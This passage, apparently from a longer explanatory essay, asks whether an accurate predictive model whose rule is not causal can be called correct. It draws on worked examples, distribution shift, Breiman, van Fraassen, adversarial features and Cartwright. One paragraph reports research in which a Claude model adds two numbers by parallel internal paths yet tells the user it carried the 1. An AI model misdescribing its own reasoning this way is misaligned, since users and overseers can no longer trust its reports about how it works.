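# Can an accurate model be called correct if the rule it learned is not causal?

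## What it means for an accurate rule not to be causal

A predictive model is a rule that takes some facts about a case, its *inputs*, and returns a guess about another fact, its *target*. In machine learning, a program searches through many candidate rules and keeps one that fits a set of examples whose targets people already know. Because the program chooses a rule by how well it fits the examples, that rule may have little to do with what causes the target. For example, a model may detect pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from the position of a metal marker that a technician laid on the patient, and still be right most of the time. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and philosophers disagree over whether such a model is correct, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because people apply the word "correct" to several different things.

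### What a test score measures

Training examples come from a population in which some kinds of case are common and others rare. That population, with its frequencies, is the *training distribution*. A model's accuracy on its training examples proves little. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) gives the extreme example of a rule that answers each case by copying the most similar training example. The rule makes no errors on the training examples, because each is most similar to itself, but it may still do badly on new cases. Developers therefore train the model on part of their data and score it on the rest, which is called *held-out testing*. The score estimates the model's *in-distribution accuracy*, which is how often the model is right, or how close its answers are, on new cases from the training distribution.

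Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions under which a model's measured error rate is a good estimate of its true error rate: the test cases played no part in producing the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. For a single rule and n such test cases, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 test cases, the chance that the true rate is more than two percentage points higher is less than one in 2,900. Neither this reasoning nor the resulting guarantee involves causes. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any wider conclusion (say, that a model with a high score on one collection of photographs is good at classifying images in general) needs further assumptions, with evidence for each.

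Ordinary test sets also hide differences between the sources of the data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, recall that the makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test a fair measure of in-distribution accuracy, but it also removes the information about how the data differ from one writer to the next, which a developer would need to guess how the model will do with new writers.

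### When the cases change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is later used on. Researchers classify shifts by what changes. In a *covariate shift*, only the mix of inputs changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In a *label shift*, the targets become more or less frequent, but each target still produces the same kinds of input. In a *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and target changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines concept shift as a change in p(y|x), the probability of the target y given the input x.

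Which of these a model can withstand depends a good deal on whether its inputs are causes or effects of the target. A *causal feature* is an input that influences the target, so changing it would change the target. An *anti-causal feature* is an effect of the target, as a symptom is of a disease. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, point out that predicting from effects is common in machine learning. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movement that produces the image, and a digit reader infers the intention from the image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same observation from around 2009 or 2010, that classifiers seemed to predict causes from effects more often than effects from causes.

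An accurate rule that is not causal has a characteristic weakness, which is that it can fail when the frequencies of the cases change. Suppose a certain ambiguous stroke turns up in 4% of written 7s and 2% of written 1s. If people write the two digits equally often, the stroke is a 7 two times out of three. If we move the digit reader to an office where 1s are four times as common as 7s, the same stroke is a 7 only one time in three, so the best answer becomes 1. The way people write each digit is the same in both places, but the best inference from image to digit changes with the digits' frequencies.

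### Setting a variable from outside

Describing causes requires a notion of intervening as well as observing. This is usually formalized with a structural causal model, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. An *intervention*, written do(X), sets the variable X from outside by replacing the function that normally produces X with a chosen value and leaving every other function unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of storks and births, which are correlated. A good predictor of the birth rate might take the number of storks as an input. But politicians couldn't use its test score to judge whether releasing more storks would raise the birth rate, because the score measures accuracy only when nobody is releasing storks.

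A small example makes the difference exact. C is a cause, Y is the target, and S is a symptom of Y; one might think of a dose of some germ, the severity of the infection, and the fever. C has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The other two arise in order:

Y = C + U, where U is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1

S = Y + V, where V is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25

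The noises are independent of C and of each other, so variances add, giving Y a variance of 2 and S a variance of 2.25. The measure of accuracy is mean squared error, the average squared difference between the prediction and Y. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 2.

When C is the only input, the best prediction of Y is C itself, because U averages zero whatever the value of C. The prediction differs from Y by U, and the error is 1.

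With both inputs, there are two pieces of evidence about Y. Given C, Y lies around C with variance 1. S is a reading of Y with an error variance of 0.25. The best combination weights each piece by the inverse of its variance, which is 1 for C and 4 for S. Dividing by their total, 5, gives the rule

prediction = 0.2C + 0.8S.

To find its error, replace S by Y + V and collect terms:

Y − 0.2C − 0.8S = 0.2(Y − C) − 0.8V = 0.2U − 0.8V.

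The variance of that gap is 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. On the training distribution, the rule that relies on the symptom has a fifth of the error of the rule that uses the cause, and no other rule based on C and S has a lower error.

Now let someone set S from outside, at random, with its old variance of 2.25. Fever readings come from a broken thermometer, say. C and Y go on as before, and anyone who looked at the values of S by themselves would notice nothing. But S no longer equals Y + V, so the earlier cancellation fails. With Y = C + U the gap is

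Y − 0.2C − 0.8S = 0.8C + U − 0.8S,

and its variance is 0.64 + 1 + 0.64 × 2.25 = 0.64 + 1 + 1.44 = 3.08. The two-input rule has become worse than always answering 0. The rule that uses C alone still has an error of 1. In the vocabulary above this is a concept shift, since the best prediction from C and S together is now just C.

If someone sets C from outside instead, both equations still hold and the gap is again 0.2U − 0.8V. The gap doesn't depend on C, so the error stays at 0.2 whatever values C takes. Raising C by 1 raises both Y and S by 1. The rule gives C a weight of only 0.2, but it gives S a weight of 0.8, so the prediction also rises by 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, which is the correct total even though neither weight is a causal effect.

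In the training distribution, among cases with the same C, those whose S is higher by 1 have a Y that is higher by 0.8 on average. The weight of 0.8 on S describes this pattern, not the effect of S on Y. That effect is zero, so setting S to 100 does not change Y.

If the broken thermometer affects a fraction p of cases, the two-input rule's average error is 0.2 + 2.88p, which reaches the causal rule's error of 1 when p is about 0.28. Below that threshold, someone who only wants a small average error, and cannot tell which readings are bad, still does better with the non-causal two-input rule. The threshold depends on how far the interventions move S. If they set it to a constant of one million instead of random readings, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' version, even rare interventions make the average error enormous.

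The example comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, with their noise parameter set to 4 and every value halved. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) traces it to a 1921 paper by Sewall Wright, a geneticist who founded the statistical study of causal diagrams. Arjovsky and colleagues also vary the noise without changing the symptom's equation. When their parameter goes from 10 to 20, the best weight on the symptom moves from about 0.91 to 0.95, while the best weight for a rule using only the cause stays at 1. Staying the same when other parts of the system change is called *invariance*, and theorems link it to causal coefficients under stated conditions.

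### Where the departure from causes can lie

A *non-causal rule* is a learned rule whose predictions do not follow the process that produces the target. The term covers quite different kinds of rules, only some of which are faulty.

The rule in the worked example uses an effect of the target. Other rules use a correlate, which accompanies the target because the two share a cause or because of how the data was collected. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tidal range and night-time brightness, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Altering the tides would not brighten the sky, yet a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do fairly well, and the relation looks very durable.

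The X-ray marker is also a correlate, but a much less reliable one. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of pneumonia detection across three American hospitals. Technicians at different hospitals put a metal token in slightly different places, and the model used the token to predict how common the disease was. That information is useless at a hospital where technicians place the token differently. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a similar failure in a thought experiment, where a network tells cows from camels by whether the landscape is green or beige and so misclassifies a cow on a beach. Rules like these are *shortcuts*, meaning non-causal rules that work on the training distribution but fail on other cases their makers cared about. The moonlight rule is also non-causal, but it is not a shortcut for someone who wants a tide table. In practice, whether a rule is causal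 is a separate question from whether anyone should object to it. Very few of the machine-learning researchers whose papers Bell and Wang reviewed defined a "spurious" correlation causally. They objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, did not generalise, was not what a person would use, or did harm.

Some rules rest on a coincidence in one data set. For 16 US presidential elections in a row, from 1940 to 2000, the result of a particular game played by Washington's football team before the vote matched whether the president's party kept the White House. A sports statistics firm noticed the pattern in 2000, and the pattern then failed in 2004, 2012 and 2016. Anyone who searched some 65,000 unrelated yes-or-no records would expect to find about one that matched all 16 results by luck. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer after giving each candidate one trial shot.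 If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye. Held-out testing normally exposes such rules, because nothing makes a coincidence in the training examples recur in new ones. It offers less protection when the held-out cases share the coincidence. If a researcher in 2000 had set aside any five of the 16 elections as a test, the football rule would have passed.

A model can also give the right output through an internal computation that differs from the expected one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its exact last digit, which combine to give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the 1. "Causal" applies only loosely here, since nothing causes 36 + 59 to be 95.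 The model's computation differs from the procedure people learn at school, but it isn't clear why it should match. The model's false description of its method is a clearer error than the unusual method itself.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer demonstration. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's answer to every possible input, and no test on inputs could tell the two apart. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, the other from standard training towards that single image. Inside, the evolved network largely kept separate features of the image separate, while the trained one split single features into disconnected pieces and mixed them with others. When Kumar and colleagues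 altered the networks' weights, the evolved one could vary a feature of the skull far more cleanly. They suspect that the same disorder in large models harms generalisation and further learning, but the evidence here comes only from networks that each draw one picture.

People who see only a network's outputs can also make the opposite mistake of inferring a bad inner model from bad behaviour. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks to continue taxi routes through Manhattan. The most accurate network made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its outputs looked little like Manhattan, and forced detours disrupted its navigation. They concluded that the underlying map was incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the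 inside of the network trained on random walks. They could read off 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and when they shifted its internal position to a spot beside the destination, its next move could finish the trip from there. The map was faithful, and the errors came mostly from overlap between the stored intersections, which made the network lose its place on long, unfamiliar routes. Strengthening the position signal removed much of this problem. So behaviour alone, good or bad, does not show what computation produced it.

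### A different fault: the wrong family of rules

A model can fail under distribution shift even when its only input is a cause of the outcome. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt calls a model *well-specified* if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution, and *mis-specified* if none does. His example is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose x causes y and y is exactly x². If the training cases have x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of about 0.006. At x = 3, that line predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9. Training on cases between 2 and 3 instead would have produced a line five times as steep. More data from the same range would not fix this error, though it would reduce overfitting, in which a model with too little data fits the noise.

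This fault is independent of the one in the C, Y, S example. In that example, the linear family was well-specified and perfectly recovered the true relation between Y and its two inputs, but that relation was still useless for determining what S does to Y. With the curve, the input is causal but the model family is wrong. Schölkopf and colleagues similarly warn that under covariate shift, a simple function that fits well where training inputs are dense may fit badly elsewhere, even if the cause-to-effect relation stays the same. Steinhardt's own remedy is to count a fitted value as good if it predicts well across many possible situations, which still judges the value by prediction, but over a wider range of cases.

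### Correct outputs, correct rules, correct claims

Seldin observes that boxers typically do not wear glasses. A model that learns this may predict "good eyesight" from the fact that a woman boxes. If her eyesight is good, the *output* is correct, but even a poor rule can get a single case right.

Calling the *rule* correct is a judgement about how it treats cases in general. This judgement is disputed because "correct" could refer to how often the rule succeeds or to whether it follows the process that produces the target. A rule that does better on one standard can do worse on the other. In the worked example, the rule that uses only the cause matches the equation for Y exactly, but its outputs are typically further from the truth than the other rule's.

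A *claim* about the world is something a person infers from the rule. The model's accuracy is evidence for the claim that people who box tend to see well, which is about a population, but not for the claim that boxing lessons improve eyesight, which is about an intervention. Similarly, the 0.8 on S correctly describes how Y differs between cases, but not what would happen to Y if someone raised S. Nobody in the debate defends the false claim. They disagree about whether a rule is worse because people could infer such a claim from it.

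Under the predictive answer, a model is correct if its predictions are close enough to what happens in the cases it covers, whatever its inputs are. Under the causal answer, a model is correct only if its rule follows the process that produces the target, and so still holds when someone intervenes. Under the decision-relative answer, a model is correct or incorrect only for a given use, so 0.2C + 0.8S may be correct for someone estimating Y but incorrect for someone trying to change it.

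## The view that correct means predicting well

Several people reached the predictive answer independently, and they did not all mean the same thing by prediction.

### Where the view comes from

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the view its most careful form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He calls a theory *empirically adequate* if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. A theory of electrons could be empirically adequate even if there were no electrons. It would still be false, because van Fraassen takes claims about electrons literally. But he thinks that science aims only at empirical adequacy, and that a scientist can accept a theory while believing only that it is empirically adequate.

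Empirical adequacy is a harder standard to meet than a high test score because it covers every observable event that ever happens, including the ones nobody observes. That includes what happens when people intervene. In the example of the cause, the target and the symptom, if some thermometers break, the rule that relies on the symptom is not empirically adequate as a claim about all thermometer readings. But the standard covers only actual events, so two theories that disagree only about interventions nobody ever makes could both meet it.

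Milton Friedman defended a similar standard for economics in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". Critics had complained that economists assume firms calculate how to maximise profits, although real managers don't. Friedman replied that unrealistic assumptions do not count against a theory if its predictions hold. He compared this assumption to the hypothesis that each leaf on a tree seeks as much sunlight as it can get, given where its neighbours are. Leaves don't seek anything, but the hypothesis predicts fairly well where they grow. Friedman also said that economics should predict the consequences of changes in circumstances. A forecasting rule that works only while nobody changes policy does not meet that requirement, so his standard is much closer to the causal view than it first appears.

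In his 1912 lecture "On the Notion of Cause", Bertrand Russell said that the law of causality survives "only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm". He observed that advanced sciences do not use the word "cause". The law of gravitation relates the positions of the planets at different times by a formula, and an astronomer can use it to calculate earlier positions from later ones as easily as later from earlier. The formula does not mark one event as the cause and another as the effect. If physics does not need causes, it seems odd to fault a predictive rule for lacking them.

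Russell's example makes the view look stronger than it is, though. A law can hold under interventions without using the word "cause", but many accurate rules fail under them. If a new planet entered the solar system, astronomers could still use the law of gravitation to work out the new orbits. The rule that detects pneumonia from a metal marker fails when used at another hospital.

### Breiman's two cultures

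The statistician Leo Breiman brought the argument to data analysis in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into responses. He thought 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, whose members assume a formula for the inside of the box, estimate its coefficients from data and read them as facts about nature. Members of the second culture treat the inside as unknown, look for any algorithm that predicts the responses, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases.

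Breiman objected that the first culture draws conclusions about its formula, which may be a poor imitation of nature. He also pointed out that a good fit doesn't establish which inputs matter. A researcher who wants the best five inputs out of 30 has about 140,000 sets to choose from, and many of them usually fit almost equally well. Breiman still wanted to learn how nature links inputs to outputs, but he thought a more accurate algorithm gave more reliable information about this.

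The journal printed replies from other statisticians. David Cox wrote that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those that produced the data, such as how the number of cancers in the United States would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. He thought such predictions become very tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Bradley Efron granted that prediction is sometimes enough, since a post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly. But he argued that the point of science is to open black boxes, and that most statistical studies ultimately aim to identify causes.

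Cox's objection to the predictive view is stronger than Efron's. Efron says that people want something besides prediction, which someone who holds the view can accept. Cox describes predictions that people do want but that held-out testing does not assess, namely predictions under changed conditions. How often such conditions favour causal rules in practice is an empirical question, and when Nastl and Hardt tested it on real data, the causal rules did worse.

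Breiman's minority culture has since become ordinary machine learning. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue that people can build machine-learning models with almost no theory of the field they are for, although scientists still need theory to use them. Most philosophers who have written on the subject disagree. If Termine and colleagues are right, scientists can use the same methods in different sciences with little change, which would be hard to explain if a good model had to start from a causal account.

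### When the wrong model predicts better

There is also a mathematical reason to separate prediction from truth, and it applies even when conditions stay the same. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, starts from a standard formula for the average squared error of a fitted model on a new case:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance.

The noise is variation in the target that no model could predict. The bias is how far the model's average prediction, across fits to many different samples, would be from the truth. The estimation variance is how much its predictions would differ between those fits. Someone who wants to explain a phenomenon tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants to predict it cares only about the total error and may accept some bias if that reduces the variance by more.

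Suppose two causes really do produce the target:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise, where the noise has variance σ².

A modeller can fit this true form, or deliberately leave out x₂. Shmueli gives the condition under which the false, shorter model predicts better. With one omitted input, it is

σ² > β₂² × R,

where R is the sum, over the training cases, of the squared part of x₂ that x₁ cannot predict. The shorter model therefore tends to win when the data are noisy, the omitted effect is small, the inputs are highly correlated or there are few cases.

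For example, let σ² be 1 and β₂ be 0.2. Scale both inputs so that their average square is 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. With 20 training cases, R is 20 × (1 − 0.81) = 3.8, so the right-hand side is only 0.15. For new cases with the same inputs, the true form has an expected error of 1 + 2/20 = 1.10, because estimating each coefficient adds 1/20. The shorter model has an expected error of 1 + 1/20 + 0.04 × 0.19, or about 1.06. With 500 training cases, the expected error is 1.004 for the true form and about 1.010 for the shorter model. The true form predicts better above about 132 training cases.

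This result partly supports the predictive view, since a forecaster with 20 cases has no obvious reason to prefer the true form when it forecasts worse. But it undermines Breiman's hope that accuracy leads to knowledge of the mechanism, because a modeller with 20 cases who concluded from the test scores that x₂ has no effect would be wrong. Shmueli herself treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, rather than equating correctness with prediction, and recommends that researchers report both. One of her examples is Ptolemy's astronomy, which navigators kept using long after astronomers had shown that it was wrong.

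### Patterns that people cannot see

People often distrust non-causal rules because they suspect that the rules rest on flukes in the training data. A 2019 experiment on image classifiers gave some evidence against this suspicion. Researchers already knew that they could fool a classifier with *adversarial examples*, which are images changed so slightly that people would not notice. In a famous case, a classifier labelled an altered picture of a panda a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers thought that such images exploited accidents of training.

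Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a new class for each training photograph, altered the photograph very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so most of the collection seemed mislabelled to a person. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the right labels.

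If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the second should have learned nothing useful and scored about 10%. It scored 63.3% when Ilyas and colleagues picked the new classes at random. They also tried a fixed rule that, for example, labelled every dog as a horse. Because the visible content was then consistently paired with the wrong class, a classifier that learned from it would have done worse than chance on ordinary photographs. The new classifier scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for normal training. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict their class. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

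Whether these patterns are non-causal depends on the target. If the target is the animal in front of the camera, the ears in the photograph and the invisible pattern are both effects of it. If the target is the label a person would give the photograph, the ears influence the label but the invisible pattern does not.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that the patterns are not noise, but argues that they need not be real features of the things in the pictures. They might be *artifacts*, which carry information but arise partly from how someone records or processes the data. For example, a viewer can use lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light source was, even though the scene itself contained no flare. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a visual migraine as he cycled through.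 The migraine perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

Buckner suggests ways to tell the two apart. Researchers can try to find out which design choices produce a pattern, or check whether very different methods find the same one. They can also intervene. Treating the migraine, for example, would not change the forest. He does not require the last test, because some sciences may have to settle for patterns that are merely stable. He also warns against dismissing a pattern because people cannot see it. Some birds, for example, see colours in each other's plumage where we see only plain dark feathers.

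Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later tried what is in effect the second of these tests in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built one set of images containing only the invisible patterns and another containing only the visible features. They trained networks on each set in four ways, one with labels and three without, and measured how useful the result was for classifying ordinary images, as a fraction of what the same method achieved with unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for the visible features and 0.307 for the invisible patterns. Li and colleagues call the invisible patterns shortcuts that work for one kind of training. A defender of the predictive view can answer that the patterns still predict the labels of new photographs, even if a network trained without labels makes little use of them.

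In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2019 experiment and got the same result, but also found another kind of adversarial example. They built alterations that fooled one network but not others trained identically from different random starting points. After small rotations, crops and similar changes to the image, the fooled network returned to the right answer about 86% of the time, compared with under 5% for ordinary adversarial examples. These flaws in individual networks were common when the alterations were very small. The 2019 experiment therefore shows that some invisible patterns are predictive, but not that every adversarial example uses one.

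### A case against requiring causes

Epidemiologists study disease largely so that governments can prevent it, and prevention means intervening. Some would therefore let machine learning help only with calculations in studies already framed in causal terms. Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, argue against making this a rule.

They compare two projects on sudden kidney injury in hospital patients, both using records of American veterans. In the first, researchers tested which factors predicted a second episode and listed them. In the second, the AI company DeepMind built a system to predict the injury, keeping whatever improved its predictions. Its developers disclaimed any causal conclusions but wanted doctors to act on its warnings, for example by reviewing a patient's drugs or fluids.

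The case for a causal requirement is that reading a barometer is a good way to predict a storm, but pushing its needle does not change the weather. Broadbent and Grote consider four grounds for the requirement:

- **Definition.** If "causal" simply means "still holds when someone intervenes", then any association that a machine finds and that passes this test is causal by definition. That is no reason to restrict how people look for it.
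- **Metaphysics.** Someone may believe that an underlying causal reality produces all associations. But philosophers disagree about what causation is, and science should not depend on one of their theories if it can avoid it.
- **Knowledge.** A prediction about an intervention may seem unjustified without causal reasoning. Broadbent and Grote reply that medicine already relies on things nobody fully understands, such as anaesthesia, because of their track record.
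- **Practice.** Looking for causes may be the most efficient way to find useful interventions. In that case researchers should do it where it works, which does not require a general rule.

They also see a drawback in the requirement. A causal study has to define its variables before it starts, and the existing categories may be poor. "Obesity", for instance, may cover several different conditions. A machine might recommend an odd mixture of changes to food prices, exercise and television programming that fits no existing category but might still work.

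Broadbent and Grote acknowledge that they had no real public-health example of this. Their argument supports letting people search without causal assumptions, but it gives no reason to trust what they find before someone has tried it. The kidney system is also a fairly easy case, because doctors do not need to know why it flags a patient if they already know what reviewing the patient's drugs and fluids does.

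### Accuracy on which cases?

Accuracy is always measured on some population, and the predictive view leaves that population unspecified. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell describes a chicken that expects food whenever it sees the farmer. The farmer feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Testing the chicken's rule on held-out days from before the killing would not have exposed the problem, because the farmer fed the chicken on all of them. Those days were the wrong population for judging the rule. A statistician with records of many chickens' whole lives could have predicted the killing without knowing anything about the farmer's motives.

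The chicken's rule is incorrect by van Fraassen's standard, as it should be, since the rule fails on an event that does happen. But the chicken can't know this before the event, because its record until then is perfect and it has no way to check the rest of the population.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that this difficulty is general. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. No test on these emeralds can therefore separate the rule "all emeralds are green" from the rule "all emeralds are grue", even though the two rules predict different colors for every emerald first examined after the date.

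Buckner explains that someone who started with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we have long used it successfully. The philosopher W. V. Quine added that evolution shaped us to notice similarities that had helped our ancestors. Buckner points out that other categories could still serve as well or better, including ones that a network might find and people would not.

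Goodman's riddle is a problem for the causal view too. A chicken that understood why farmers feed chickens would have made better predictions, but its understanding would also have come from past cases. For any causal law that fits all the evidence so far, someone can define a grue-like alternative that fits equally well but makes different predictions about tomorrow. Both views need a further reason to expect one pattern to continue rather than another.

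### Predicting well in many situations

If accuracy on one population is too weak a standard, one repair is Steinhardt's remedy of judging a fitted value by its predictions in many situations, including ones that did not happen but could have. Anyone who wants to learn about causes must include situations in which someone carries out the relevant intervention. Steinhardt's example is that margarine consumption correlates with the divorce rate. A rule that uses this may predict well in the data at hand, but it would fail in a situation where a government restricted margarine to save marriages. (One reader objected that this correlation looks like plain coincidence, as the football rule was.)

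Steinhardt wants the same standard to apply to things nobody observes directly, such as what a shopper prefers. Suppose a model infers preferences from purchases but has no record of the weather. People buy more cold drinks on hot days, so the model may attribute the increase to some other input that happened to vary with temperature. It could still predict well on the original data. Requiring it to predict well in other situations too would expose the mistake wherever the preference would affect what the shopper does. Steinhardt admits it is unclear how to train a model to this standard, because developers rarely have data from situations that never happened.

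Steinhardt also mentions that some people define a causal relationship as a robust correlation, though he doesn't adopt that definition. A commenter on his essay objected that the eye colours of siblings have a very stable correlation, but neither causes the other, since both depend on the parents' genes.

The objection is sound against the definition, and it also shows that Steinhardt's proposal depends largely on which situations are listed. A rule that predicts one sibling's eye colour from the other's will work in most countries and most decades. It fails only if the situations include one where somebody changes one sibling's eye colour, for example with coloured contact lenses. If the list leaves out such interventions, the rule meets the standard. If the list includes every possible intervention, the standard is almost the same as the causal view, though stated in terms of prediction.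 Predictive accuracy cannot determine which situations belong on the list.

### Does success show that a model represents the world?

Philosophers have long argued over whether successful theories are true, and the same question now arises for machine learning models. Scientific realists hold that successful science describes the world roughly as it is, including the parts nobody can observe. Anti-realists such as van Fraassen think success does not justify this belief.

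In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2018) write that the spread of machine learning "just might" bring the triumph of anti-realism. They call the output of many algorithms "naked predictions", meaning numbers with no account of what exists or how it works. If such predictions are enough for science, theories about hidden things must offer some further benefit to be worth having.

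Hooker and Hooker look for that benefit and mostly fail to find a decisive one. For example, a theory of gravity lets a physicist apply what she learned in our solar system to another, but an algorithm with enough data could predict the second system directly. They suspect that algorithms may predict poorly when a system abruptly changes its pattern of behaviour, because tiny rounding errors can then have large effects, but they do not regard this as settled. They are left with the benefit that people value knowing what the world is made of for its own sake. They call this a compelling defence of realism, so their conclusion supports anti-realism less than their opening does.

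Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same success. The *no-miracles argument* for realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. They argue that if this argument is sound, so is a similar one concluding that successful AI systems accurately represent their targets. They do not claim that either argument is sound.

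Their main example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. At a 2020 competition, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. They think such accuracy would be very unlikely if the system systematically misrepresented protein shapes.

Van Fraassen answered the original argument by saying that scientists discard theories that fail, so the success of the surviving ones is no surprise. One could say the same of a trained network. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that selection explains why the survivors as a group are successful, but not what makes any one of them successful. Wimbledon's qualifying rules explain why all the finalists are good, but a particular finalist is good because of her technique and fitness. Likewise, if AlphaFold 2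 had appeared in its current form without being trained, it would predict just as well, and something about its present state would have to explain why.

The argument also depends on how common accurate systems are. If they are rare enough, a successful system is probably inaccurate, even if accurate systems usually succeed and inaccurate ones usually fail. Rowbottom and colleagues therefore use a version that accounts for how often systems of the same kind succeed. In their illustration, which concerns theories, accurate ones succeed 90% of the time, inaccurate ones 10%, and 30% succeed overall. It follows that 25% of the theories are accurate, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Of the successful theories, 0.225/0.3, or 75%, are accurate.

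That result depends heavily on the 10% success rate for inaccurate systems. If that rate were 25% and the other two figures stayed the same, only about 8% of all systems and about 23% of successful ones would be accurate. A system that relies on a shortcut can also succeed, and nobody knows how common shortcuts are across science. The argument is therefore stronger for AlphaFold 2, which did well on proteins whose shapes its developers did not have, than for a classifier that scores well on photographs like those it was trained on.

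Representing a target accurately is also different from following its causes. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape using the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins, because related proteins tend to fold alike. Those related proteins have no influence on how the protein itself folds. The system could therefore represent the finished shape very accurately without following the folding process that produces it.

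## The view that correct means capturing causes

Russell concluded from physics that science can manage without causes. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, answered that people need causes to tell which actions will work. She agreed with Russell that nobody can derive causal laws from *laws of association*, which state how often things occur together, but she took this as a reason to keep both kinds of law.

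### Living longer and buying insurance

Cartwright received a letter from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. The company told her that its policyholders live longer, on average, than customers of insurers that serve the general public, but that buying a policy would not make her live longer.

In *How To Do Things With Causes*, Cartwright (2009) returned to the letter thirty years later and linked the policy's low price to how long college professors tend to live. A model that predicted long life from a TIAA policy could still be accurate, and an insurer could use it to set prices. But buying a policy is not an effective way to live longer, while giving up smoking is. Cartwright regards this difference as a fact that holds whatever anyone believes or wants. Canal builders in Central America similarly discovered that spraying oil on swamps curbs malaria but burying contaminated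 blankets does not.

Someone who believes only in associations could reply that the company's comparison is too crude. Among people with the same job, health and income, policyholders presumably live no longer than anyone else, so an association measured within such groups would give the right advice. Cartwright's main argument is that you need causal knowledge to choose the right groups.

Cartwright's first example is smoking and exercise. Suppose smoking raises the rate of heart disease from 4% to 6% among people who exercise, and from 18% to 22% among people who don't. Suppose also that half the population smokes, and that 90% of smokers but only 10% of non-smokers exercise. Then 7.6% of smokers have heart disease (0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 22%), compared with 16.6% of non-smokers. Smoking looks protective in the whole population even though it does harm in both groups. Statisticians call this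 reversal *Simpson's paradox*. To find the effect of smoking, Cartwright compares smokers with non-smokers inside each group, then averages the results, weighting each group by its size. Half the population exercises, so the rate would be 14% if everyone smoked and 11% if nobody did.

This works because exercise affects heart disease. Splitting a population by something irrelevant can also reverse an association, and then the result is misleading. Cartwright's real example is Berkeley's graduate school, which rejected a larger share of women than of men. When researchers compared applicants department by department, the difference largely disappeared, because women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most people. Many readers took this as a defence of the school. But nobody would have accepted a similar table that split applicants by roller-skating ability, because skating presumably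 doesn't cause rejection, whereas applying to a crowded department does. Cartwright adds that a misleading split may be stable over time and across random samples, so statistical tests may not expose it.

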